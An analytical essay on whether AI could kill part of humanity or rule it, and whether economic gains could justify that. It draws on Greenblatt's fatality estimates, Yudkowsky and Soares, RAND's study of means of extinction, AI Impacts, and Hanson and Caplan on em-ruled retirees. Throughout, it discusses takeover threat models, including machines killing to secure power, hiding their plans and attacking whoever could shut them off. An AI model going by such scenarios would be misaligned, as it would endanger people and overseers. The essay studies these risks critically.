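# Partial extinction or subjugation by machines, and whether economic progress could justify it

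## Stating the question: who dies, who rules, and what acceptance means

Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns human extinction. But machines might instead kill a large part of humanity, or rule people without killing them. Because the survivors may be far richer than before, someone may argue that the economic progress justified the killing or subjugation, an argument that extinction mostly does not invite. To judge this argument, we need to know which outcome the speaker has in mind, how strong the claim is, and in what sense a death can be exchanged for anything.

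Partial extinction means that machines kill a large part of humanity but not all of it. Subjugation is a lasting condition in which machines hold the deciding power over living humans, whether or not the machines treat them well. A takeover is an event in which machines seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, informal notes from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover in nearly the same way but excludes cases where machines gain power through trades with humans that the machines largely honour. The exclusion matters because subjugation can happen without a takeover. People could hand over the running of firms, armies and courts one contract at a time, and end up unable to take any of it back.

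"Partial extinction" is a loose phrase, because a species is extinct only when its last member has died. Related terms are not much more precise. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, call an event omnicidal if it kills all or almost all humans. Redwood Research reserves "extinction" for the case where every human is dead within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. Under these definitions, an event that killed 99.9% of people would presumably be omnicide but not extinction, since some eight million people would still be alive. Forecasts also depend on the wording. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a secondhand summary of several forecasts, reports a survey that defined "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe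 and a 3% chance of causing extinction.

### The outcomes, and an invented case

It helps to ask separately how many people die and who holds power afterwards.

| Who dies | Who holds power afterwards | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Machines, or nobody | Extinction |
| A large part of humanity | Machines | Partial extinction with subjugation |
| A large part of humanity, in a takeover that fails | Humans | Partial extinction without subjugation |
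| Nobody | Machines | Subjugation |

Redwood Research points out that a failed attempt by machines to seize power could still kill a great many people, so we can't infer from humans staying in charge that most of them survived. Killing people and ruling them can also overlap. Redwood's notes count someone as dead if machines alter him without informed consent so deeply that he becomes an extremely different person, for example by rewiring his brain to approve of them. He would still be alive in the ordinary sense, and about as thoroughly subjugated as anyone could be.

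The one-in-ten case is a hypothetical that puts numbers on the bargain. In it, machines kill 820 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, and the incomes of the other 7.38 billion rise tenfold, so that someone who lived on $10,000 a year now lives on $100,000. The case does not specify who rules afterwards, so readers can consider it with and without subjugation and see whether their judgement changes.

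### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Discussions of AI risk rely heavily on the term "existential risk", which covers a narrower set of outcomes than those we might call intolerable. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) counts a risk as existential if it threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. He classifies risks by scope, which runs from a single person to all or almost all future generations, and by severity, which runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Existential risks are at the far end of both scales, crushing for nearly everyone who will ever live.

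Extinction is obviously an existential risk, and permanent subjugation can be one too. Bostrom's classes of existential risk include "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the highest level of technology it could feasibly attain, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. Cruel and permanent machine rule would be such a dystopia. Comfortable machine rule is harder to classify, and Bostrom concedes that calling any future a flawed realization requires a value judgement.

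Both definitions rely heavily on permanence, which is hard to establish. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines an observer shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the whole world. The regime looks permanent, but the observer cannot be certain that it is, and if it fell after a few years, the takeover would not have destroyed most of the value of the future. Greaves suggests defining the catastrophe by how much the event lowers the value one could reasonably expect the future to have, which an observer can at least try to estimate at the time.

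Mass death followed by recovery might not count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only killing everyone cancels all the history that might have followed. If the surviving 1% rebuilt, even the 99% war might not qualify. The one-in-ten case falls far short of an existential catastrophe. It would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-2010s, and neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's would cover it unless the killing brought on a lasting collapse or permanent machine rule.

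It would still kill about ten times as many people as the Second World War. Whether an event is existential depends on what it does to humanity's long-run future, and an event that isn't existential can still be intolerable. Bostrom also says outright that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, since it might prevent a worse one. Pointing out that "it isn't an existential risk" is therefore not enough to justify the bargain.

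### How much the speaker is claiming

A person who talks about the one-in-ten case may be asserting any of the following:

1. Machines could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest richer.
2. They probably will, if AI development continues.
3. The result would be better than the alternative on some stated measure, such as total income.
4. Going ahead would be acceptable, all things considered.

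One coherent scenario is enough to support the claim that partial extinction or subjugation by machines could happen. Showing that it is likely requires evidence about how machines will behave and how well people will control them. Whether it would be good is a separate question. The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan have argued over a machine-dominated future, and readers can follow such an argument only if they distinguish describing a future from endorsing it.

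Mistakes are easy to miss in the step from measuring an outcome to judging it acceptable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates when launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would increase the life expectancy of people alive today. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Judging a launch acceptable on the basis of such a result requires at least two further premises: that the measure omits nothing important, and that the people making the decision are entitled to make it for everyone else. Both premises are contestable, and a calculation of expected years or incomes does not establish either of them.

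The word "rational" raises a similar problem. Whether a gamble is rational for one person depends on what she stands to lose. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait for better odds. So there may be no arrival date that is rational for everyone. A rational policy must also account for things that individuals' calculations leave out. No one fully controls when the technology arrives, a pause in one country may shift the work to a less careful one, and governments that sign an agreement may cheat on it. Whether the gamble is morally permissible is a separate question. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A woman of 85 may reasonably stake her own life on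 an operation that kills one patient in ten, but she has no right to sign her neighbour up for it.

Accepting a harm as the "price" of economic progress means knowingly going ahead with something that may cause it, on the ground that the gain is worth it. A person can accept deaths in this sense while hoping that they never happen and thinking them fairly unlikely. If a laboratory had no reason to think its system dangerous and the system killed people anyway, the deaths would be an accident. If a group built a system in order to kill people, the deaths would be its aim, and any rise in incomes would be incidental. The machines' reasons for killing make no difference. If they killed people because it made a takeover easier, the deaths would still be a price for developers who foresaw this and carried on.

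The comparison with ordinary buying fails in two ways. First, a buyer in a shop pays for what they receive, whereas in the one-in-ten case 820 million people die and others receive the benefits. Second, the deaths may not be needed to get those benefits. If a slower or safer route led to the same tenfold incomes, the deaths would only have saved time, and a defender of the bargain would have to show that the time was worth 820 million lives. The bargain is easiest to defend if no such route exists, but that is a generous assumption.

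### Expected value, and whose value it is

The standard tool for comparing gambles is expected value. Multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, and add the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose that in the one-in-ten case the deaths fall at random, and take a person's present income as 1. Beforehand she has a 10% chance of death, which a count of income enters as 0, and a 90% chance of an income of 10. Her expected income is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, or nine times what she has now. If everyone starts with the same income, the world total rises by the same factor, from 8.2 billion units to 73.8 billion. By this measure the bargain is very good, and it would still be good if the machines killed 89% of humanity, because 0.11 × 10 is 1.1, which is more than 1. A measure with that result is not trustworthy, and the fault is in the zero, which treats being dead as the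 same as having no money. The formula works with whatever values people put into it, and most of the dispute about the bargain is over those values.

The dispute is also about whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who already exist. In the one-in-ten case, that means weighing 820 million deaths against larger incomes for 7.38 billion people. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist later, and they can far outnumber everyone now alive. Bostrom's 2013 article supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time, which gives at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. On the same figures, a change in that risk of about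 eight millionths of a percentage point matters as much as all 820 million deaths in the one-in-ten case. Someone who reasoned this way would care much less about those deaths than about whether the bargain made later extinction or permanent subjugation more or less likely.

Bostrom's advice on existential risk differs greatly depending on which view he takes. In 2013, taking the impersonal view, he proposed as a rule of thumb maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In 2026 he took the person-affecting view and found that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, since everyone now living will die fairly soon if nothing changes. But the person-affecting view is not always the less cautious one. It can also count against a gamble if the people now alive have more to lose than to gain. The impersonal view, for its part, yields its enormous numbers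 only if adding a happy person to the world is good in the same way as helping one who is already here. Greaves notes that this assumption is contested in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures containing different numbers of people.

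## Checking whether machines would kill some people and spare others

In the one-in-ten case, some people must survive to earn the higher incomes. But machines strong enough to kill 820 million people despite human resistance might be strong enough to kill everyone, and if they had no reason to kill everyone, they might have no reason to kill anyone. If both were true, machines would kill either everyone or no one, and nobody could ever trade some people's lives for other people's incomes.

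Whether machines would kill some people and spare others depends on how much power the machines have, what motives they act on, and whether they still need people. A machine's "motive" here means whatever its behaviour reliably favours, which doesn't require the machine to have feelings.

### Three routes to death after a takeover

In notes on fatalities written for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has happened and works out how people would die.

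Machines may kill to seize or keep power. Greenblatt expects more deaths by this route if the machines are weaker, because a machine with only a modest advantage has to account for how people will respond. Failed attempts could add to the deaths, and if many rogue systems exist, at least one is more likely to gain from something like a pandemic. But a machine might do better by killing few people, for example to keep human allies during a transition. Greenblatt concludes that this route could kill most of humanity or almost nobody.

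People may also die as a by-product of industrial expansion. Machines that held all the power might boil the oceans, take the biosphere apart, or eventually dismantle the Earth to get more energy and materials, even if they bore no one ill will. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed review of possible causes, likewise describes a system that alters the environment on a large scale and kills people out of indifference to their survival. Greenblatt thinks this expansion would kill everyone unless the machines had a reason to prevent it.

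The last route is an active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Training might produce such a wish, since AI systems learn from material that is largely about humans. A machine might also harm people to threaten another party that cares about them. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely, giving them about an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

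### Why a slight motive could be enough

Greenblatt's reason for expecting survivors concerns the second route. He argues that keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of the vast resources that a machine civilisation would eventually have if it spread beyond the Earth. The machines would have to build shelters, move people into them, and postpone the most destructive work until they were safe. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would take well under a billionth of the resources the machines would ultimately control, which is like a person with $10,000 giving up less than a thousandth of a cent.

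If keeping people alive takes so little, a machine would not have to care much about them to do it. It might care slightly because of something in its training, or it might expect a reward from others who care, such as an alien civilisation that it meets later. Greenblatt also allows for "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each has reasoned that the other will do the same. This is a speculative basis for expecting anyone to survive, and he admits that the machine would have to care about such trades.

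He also lists conditions under which a slight motive to spare people would fail to protect them. A machine might be so impatient that even a month's delay would be a serious loss to it, although an impatient machine would also have less reason to attempt a takeover. Several machines might be in an industrial race in which any machine that paused to protect people would lose a substantial share of its resources. Or a machine might have the motive but never act on it, much as human organisations rarely attend to tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

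Even where a slight motive to spare people works, it does little to block the other two routes. A machine that would spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive may still kill many of them if that improves its chance of winning. The middle outcome can therefore come about without contradiction. People die while the machines are fighting for control and killing is useful, and the rest survive because sparing them takes few resources once control is secure.

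Machines with only a slight motive to spare people might also leave the survivors with little. Greenblatt notes that such a motive is compatible with boiling the oceans while people live in shelters. The cost argument does not imply that anyone's income would rise tenfold, so a defender of the bargain would need another argument for that premise.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that machines would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He then allows for a 30% chance of a much larger motive, which would overcome most of the reasons a slight motive might fail, and for some chance that the machines would not want to expand fast at all. After these adjustments, he estimates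 a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity.

| Route | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | No figure given |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already caused extinction | No figure given | 5% | About 25% |

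The extinction column adds up to 24%, and Greenblatt settles on about 25%. For the other 75% of cases he estimates that around 35% of people die from all the causes together, a figure that he states without a separate derivation. The expected share of humanity killed is then:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

With 8.2 billion people alive, that comes to an average of about 4.2 billion deaths, roughly half of them from the cases where everyone dies. The average covers very different outcomes, some with hardly any deaths and some with no survivors, so it is not a forecast that half of humanity will die. The estimate also assumes that a takeover happens. Someone who thinks a takeover is 10% likely would divide these figures by ten, which gives a 2.5% chance of extinction by this path.

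In these figures, Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual. He counts people whom machines alter beyond recognition, and people whose minds machines copy into computers without their consent, unless on reflection they would be fine with the copying. He leaves out other fates that are as bad as death or worse but do not fit his definition, so the toll would understate how badly things had gone for the living.

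Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He did not have time to discuss in detail why machines might keep people alive, though any case for expecting survivors depends on those reasons, and he sets aside the possibility that the world is a simulation. He also says that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% should make little difference to what anyone does, because humans would lose power either way and the future would probably be much worse. That is reasonable advice for someone trying to prevent a takeover, but the number of deaths is central for anyone who proposes to accept them in return for income.

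### The case that nobody would be spared

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, reject the slight-motive argument. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contend that people would benefit only if a machine cared about them in precisely the right way, which is a narrow target. They doubt that a machine would pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in its training data, and they expect its other preferences to distort any it did pick up. They compare this with conservationists, who value nature but would still rid it of child-killing mosquitoes if they could. A machine that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change it first.

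But people survive in many of their examples. A machine might govern people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, or fulfil their wishes for vengeance along with their nobler ones, or put copies of their brains into a simulation where the first to master the environment becomes a permanent dictator. These outcomes support the claim that a machine that cared slightly about people would not bring about a good future, but they are much weaker evidence that it would leave no survivors. Part of the disagreement with Greenblatt is also about what "dead" means, since he would count many of the edited or copied people as dead.

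But Yudkowsky and Soares also make the stronger claim. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that a machine would most likely consume the Earth for resources and that everyone would die. They call survival a niche scenario but say their book's title doesn't express complete certainty.

A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of his argument but disputed one number, the chance that the machines would care even slightly about people, which he could not put above 10 to 15%. He gave about 1% to a preference from training, because instilling one would require alignment work (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to go very well, and in that case a takeover would probably not have happened. He gave another 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10% to dealings with aliens, who would have to be sad about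 the loss of humans in particular, even if a trillion happy beings of some other kind existed instead.

Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 10 to 15%, while keeping his 20% failure rate, gives only an 8 to 12% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. Industrial expansion would then kill most or all people in roughly nine cases out of ten, before adjusting for larger motives or a slower expansion. Changing this one input moves the answer from "probably some survivors" to "probably none", and neither figure for it comes from an experiment. The reader's point about training seems strong, because a takeover is itself evidence that the attempt to make machines care about people went badly, and an estimate conditional on takeover has to account for that. The point is weaker against the other sources of a motive, which do not depend on how well the training went.

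The argument that sparing people would take only a tiny share of machines' resources also has a gap that does not depend on these probabilities. A billionth of everything that machines could reach may still be an enormous amount, perhaps a whole galaxy. A machine that slightly prefers one more galaxy to people's survival would kill them, however small a fraction of the total that galaxy is. A slight motive to spare people therefore protects them only if the machine sets aside a small share of its resources for them, whatever the absolute amount, or considers killing them bad enough that a small gain in resources would not outweigh it. Most humans have a motive of this kind, and few would kill the inhabitants of another planet for a slightly bigger empire. It is unknown whether machines would have one, and this matters more to people's survival than the exact share of resources needed to spare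 them.

### The case that killing everyone is hard, or pointless

Other writers doubt that machines would kill everyone, for reasons unrelated to kindness. In the Scientific American opinion article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a study he led of whether AI could exterminate humanity if it tried. His team tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at three means of killing people and ignored whether a machine would want to.

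The team judged that some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if a machine launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. Engineered disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and the main obstacle would then be reaching communities that cut themselves off. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the Earth too hot for anyone to live on.

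Vermeer therefore finds that extinction would be very hard to cause, but possible. A machine would have to aim for it, control the relevant physical systems, win human help and hide its plans. It would also have to keep operating without people, because it would need to kill the survivors after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a judgement about what people would accept, which his findings on warheads and gases cannot settle.

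The study makes partial extinction look quite plausible, because many attempts to kill everyone would leave some survivors. This does little to support the economic bargain, since people who survived a nuclear winter or a plague by hiding in remote places would not be ten times richer. The study also leaves out Greenblatt's industrial expansion, in which machines need no weapons.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that machines would doom themselves by killing everyone too early. It is replying to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody on Earth falls over dead within the same second. Data centres need electricity, and people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The specialised chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and particular engineers hold much of the knowledge.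 A machine might work out how to do all of this alone, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practice. People would notice a machine learning to run chip factories more easily than one lying about its intentions.

The argument applies only to machines with long-term goals, which have a reason to stay in existence. A system that did not care what happened next year might kill everyone even if that ended its own existence, though it would also have less reason to seize power. A critical reader commented that the machine plainly needs people for some time, that the interesting question is how long, and that the post overstates the difficulties by missing obvious partial solutions. The criticism seems fair, because dependence on people gives the machine a reason to delay killing them only until robots can run the supply chain.

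Machines' dependence on human workers also would not protect everyone equally. AI Impacts considers whether a machine might enslave or persuade the people with the necessary skills until it has learned to replace them, and answers that winning over so many people in so many countries would be hard. If the machine succeeded anyway, it would have a reason to keep chip engineers and power-plant crews alive, along with the farmers and doctors who support them, but no comparable reason to keep anybody else alive. Even if machines need human workers too much to kill everyone, the result could therefore still be partial extinction with subjugation.

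The economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligence would not need to kill anyone. He is responding to the claim that it would kill people because they threaten its existence. Gans replies that people are declining to slow AI down because it is so valuable to them, so they would be unlikely to threaten it. A superintelligence would have this reason to kill people only after it stopped being economically valuable to them. Gans allows that this could happen, but he thinks the serious dangers come earlier, when malicious people can use AI that is not yet superintelligent.

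This argument covers only one motive, self-defence. It doesn't rule out a machine killing people because they are in the way of its power stations. It also treats people as a single customer, but a company may value AI in general and still switch off a particular system to replace it with a better one. That system would have something to fear, and might attack only the people able to switch it off. So even self-defence need not lead a machine to kill everyone or no one.

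The disagreements become easier to trace with the assumptions side by side.

| Source | Machines' power | Machines' motives | Need for people | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Effectively total after takeover | Probably at least a slight motive to keep people alive | None in the long run | Anything from few deaths to extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Total | Strange goals that living people do not serve | None | Almost certainly extinction |
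| RAND | Limited by physical means | Extinction, by stipulation | Must end before the killing can finish | Mass death, with extinction very hard |
| AI Impacts | Enough to kill everyone at once | Long-term goals, so self-preservation | High, for power and chips | No early extinction |
| Gans | Enough to kill everyone | Self-defence | Not discussed, but people value the machine | No killing while that lasts |

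The middle outcome, in which machines kill some people and spare others, remains plausible after this comparison. Machines would kill everyone if they had total power, no need of people and no motive to spare them, but some people could survive if any one of these conditions didn't hold. Machines would kill no one only if they had no use for killing at any stage, including while competing with people for control. It is easy enough to imagine machines that fit neither description.

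### Whether the survivors would stay alive

Partial extinction might still be a stage on the way to extinction, and the answer turns on what is keeping the survivors alive.

If machines spare people because they need workers, those people lose that protection once the machines no longer need them. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live on as retirees in an economy that machines run, but something other than their usefulness would have to protect them.

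If people survive because the machines failed to reach them, what happens next depends largely on whether the machines try again. A damaged civilisation is also more vulnerable to the next disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a breakdown in power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable, but still thinks total extinction would be very hard to bring about, even through several catastrophes combined. He also cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. That is a far larger share of the population than in the one-in-ten case, but some people survived, and many of them then lived under European rule. The comparison is limited because machines, unlike a virus, could deliberately search for survivors.

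A motive to keep people alive could protect them for much longer. In Greenblatt's account, sparing people hinders the machines mostly by delaying them at the start, and after that delay they have little to gain by killing the people in the shelters. But the motive would have to last, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that a young AI's preference for people's freedom, if it had one, would not survive once the AI began to reflect on its goals and modify itself. A later race between machines could also mean they would have to give up more to keep people alive. Greenblatt's definition of extinction covers the 300 years after the takeover, so his estimate doesn't cover what happens later.

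Someone who offers tenfold incomes in exchange for one death in ten is assuming that the killing happens only once. Suppose instead that the survivors of the one-in-ten case face a 1% chance of extinction every year from then on. The chance that humanity lasts another 50 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60%. If the population stayed at 7.38 billion, the roughly 40% chance of extinction would add about 2.9 billion expected deaths to the original 820 million.

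### Forecasts of mass death and of extinction

Many well-known estimates can't be used to separate these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) explains that people use "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, to mean the chance of extinction, of civilisation collapsing, or of humanity losing control over society. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put his own figure at 10 to 20%, describes such numbers as gut feeling. Surveys can also group different outcomes together. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome".

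The latest forecast with a clear threshold is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. That threshold is almost exactly the death toll in the one-in-ten case. They answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

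| By the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any event could kill a tenth of humanity. The published highlights give no separate figure for extinction, which "more than 10%" also covers, so the table's figures are upper limits on the probability of the middle outcome. The speed of progress also affects the bargain, because a tenfold rise in incomes presumably requires something closer to the rapid scenario, in which the median expert thinks the catastrophe is about five times as likely by 2100.

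The most recent exercise to cover both thresholds is a forecasting tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The experts' median forecasts were 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction by 2100. Big Think also reports the medians of the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, which were 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups put most of the catastrophe risk in outcomes with survivors. Subtracting the extinction figure from the catastrophe figure leaves about three quarters of the experts' risk and four fifths of the superforecasters'. These shares are rough, because the difference between two medians need not be the median difference.

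In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants who disagreed about the danger of AI tried to find out why. The concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. The researchers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die, from any cause, within some five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% on the concerned side and 1% on the sceptical side. The study defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with the world's population or economy staying tiny for a million years. That definition would exclude a world where machines killed billions of people and then ran a booming economy while ruling a few hundred million survivors.

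A public forecasting question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) comes closest to a direct test of whether machines that killed many people would kill nearly everyone. Forecasters suppose that an AI catastrophe occurs and predict whether it will cut the human population by 95% or more. The combined answer to the question, which a user named Tamay wrote, was 45% with 241 forecasters, and the range shown beside it ran from 13% to 86%. The answer has also stood at 68%, with 226 forecasters, and a Metaculus list of questions shows it at 22%. At different times, then, forecasters gave a 32% to 78% chance that such a catastrophe would leave more than a twentieth of humanity alive. Swings this large suggest that they have no settled view of how it would unfold.

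### When a scenario is badly specified

Someone who predicts partial extinction, such as machines killing a tenth of humanity, should be able to explain why the killing stops. People might have defeated an attempted takeover, the machines might have won and had no use for further killing, or they might still need workers. Each explanation leads to a different future for the survivors, and someone who cannot choose between them has no basis for saying that the survivors will be rich, or that they will still be alive in 20 years.

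The scenario should also identify whom the machines spare. In Vermeer's scenarios, the survivors would tend to be people in isolated places, whereas machines that depend on the supply chain would be more likely to spare technicians. Machines that kill to secure power might concentrate on soldiers and officials, or on whoever controls the off switch. If they kill by clearing land for industry, the victims may be whoever lives on it. The economic gain depends on who dies, because losing 820 million people at random would disrupt production differently from losing the entire workforce of the power industry.

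By this standard, the one-in-ten case is badly specified, because it doesn't explain why the machines would stop at 820 million deaths or say who would die. It can still be used to test moral judgements, since the reader can stipulate the numbers and ask what they would justify. But anyone who offers it as a forecast needs to explain how the machines' power, motives and dependence on people would result in one death in ten and a working economy, and why the machines would let the survivors keep what they earn.

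## Judging machine rule when people are left alive

If the machines stopped killing and the survivors kept what they earned, the 7.38 billion people left in the one-in-ten case would be ten times richer than before, and machines might hold the deciding power over all of them. Some people would say that these survivors had lost nothing important. Writers were already making and attacking that argument in the age of steam.

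### Butler's domestic animals

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machinery and translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The "Book of the Machines" warns that machines will come to stand above people as people stand above animals. It also reports that some people don't mind this, because machines will probably treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs, and humans may live better as domestic animals than they do now. These people add that the change will be too slow to wound anyone's pride, and that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money.

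The treatise's author hardly tries to refute this argument. He replies that he has nothing in common with people who argue in this way, that the thought of machines surpassing his descendants horrifies him, and that the country should destroy the mechanical improvements of the last 300 years. This gives readers who do not share his horror no reason to change their minds.

Butler had already identified a weakness in the argument that machines would be kind to people. In *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he explains that machines would treat people well because they need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But he adds that machines may eventually learn to reproduce by themselves, since people have an interest in developing machines that can. Machines that no longer need people might then stop treating them well.

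Even while machines need people, the comparison with livestock is not very comforting. The people in the treatise claim that eating meat has made animals happier, so their idea of kind treatment includes slaughter. Machines that needed human workers also would not need all of them, just as a farmer can kill a tenth of his herd and stay in business.

### Hanson's retirees

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a version of machine rule in which "ems", his word for human minds copied into computers, run the economy and do nearly all the work. Humans can no longer earn wages, but they owned everything the em economy grew from, and they can keep their land, shares, bonds and patents. Hanson expects most of them to live far from the em cities, comfortably retired on their investments.

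In a review of the book for Econlib, Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's explanation of why ems might leave these retirees alone. People today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they have social ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems on which everyone relies. Ems who shared those systems with humans would have a similar reason to hold back. They would not expect to become human, but some ems would retire too and be vulnerable in similar ways. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom still thought only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking their property.

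A reader of that post objected that robots could easily coordinate against humans, because it is clear who belongs to which group. This is a serious problem for the analogy, since workers expect to become pensioners themselves and many have retired parents. Governments have also seized the property of ethnic minorities while enforcing contracts for everybody else, so a legal system can survive an expropriation if it is clear enough who the victims will be.

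While the protection lasted, the retirees could become very rich. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, so humans who kept a constant share of it would be ten times richer in under four months. Caplan finds this wildly implausible and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. If growth rose from 3% to 6% a year, a tenfold rise in output would take about 40 years. If Caplan is right about growth, people would live under the new arrangement for decades before receiving the income that was supposed to justify it.

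### How small chances add up

Caplan's main objection to the retirees argument is about time. Ems run much faster than human brains, and on Hanson's account they live through millennia in one human year. Caplan reasons that even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance of expropriation in one human year is around 40%. He doesn't state the number of generations, but 100 gives his result. Humans keep their property only if all 100 leave them alone, so the chance that they lose it is:

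1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.61 = 0.39

Hanson expects the age of em to last a year or two. Over two years, or 200 generations, the chance rises to about 63%.

The sum assumes that the chance is the same for every generation and that the generations are independent, so 50 peaceful generations would be no evidence that the 51st will be peaceful. The second assumption is wrong if the uncertainty is mostly about what kind of society ems will build. Suppose there is a 90% chance that em society is stable and never expropriates humans, and a 10% chance that it is unstable, with a 5% risk of expropriation in each generation. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5% (10% of 5%). But the total risk over 100 generations is only about 10%, because a stable society adds no risk however long it lasts.

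The chance per generation could also change over time. In *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (Skenazy, 2016), a newspaper columnist's account of a debate between the two economists, Caplan said that the first five generations might spare humans out of leftover gratitude. That gratitude would presumably fade, and the risk would grow. Hanson expects humans' share of income to fall slowly, which could lower or raise the risk, since the retirees would have less to steal relative to the whole economy but also less power to defend it. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which Caplan chose as an illustration. With a chance of 0.05% per generation instead of 0.5%, the risk over 100 generations falls to about 5%.

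Hanson's reply, *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, does not dispute the arithmetic. He writes that he offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he can say little about what happens after the age of em even if humans survive it. Caplan asked in a rejoinder, again on Econlib, whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's later post *Caplan Audits Age of Em* deals with other disagreements and does not answer that question.

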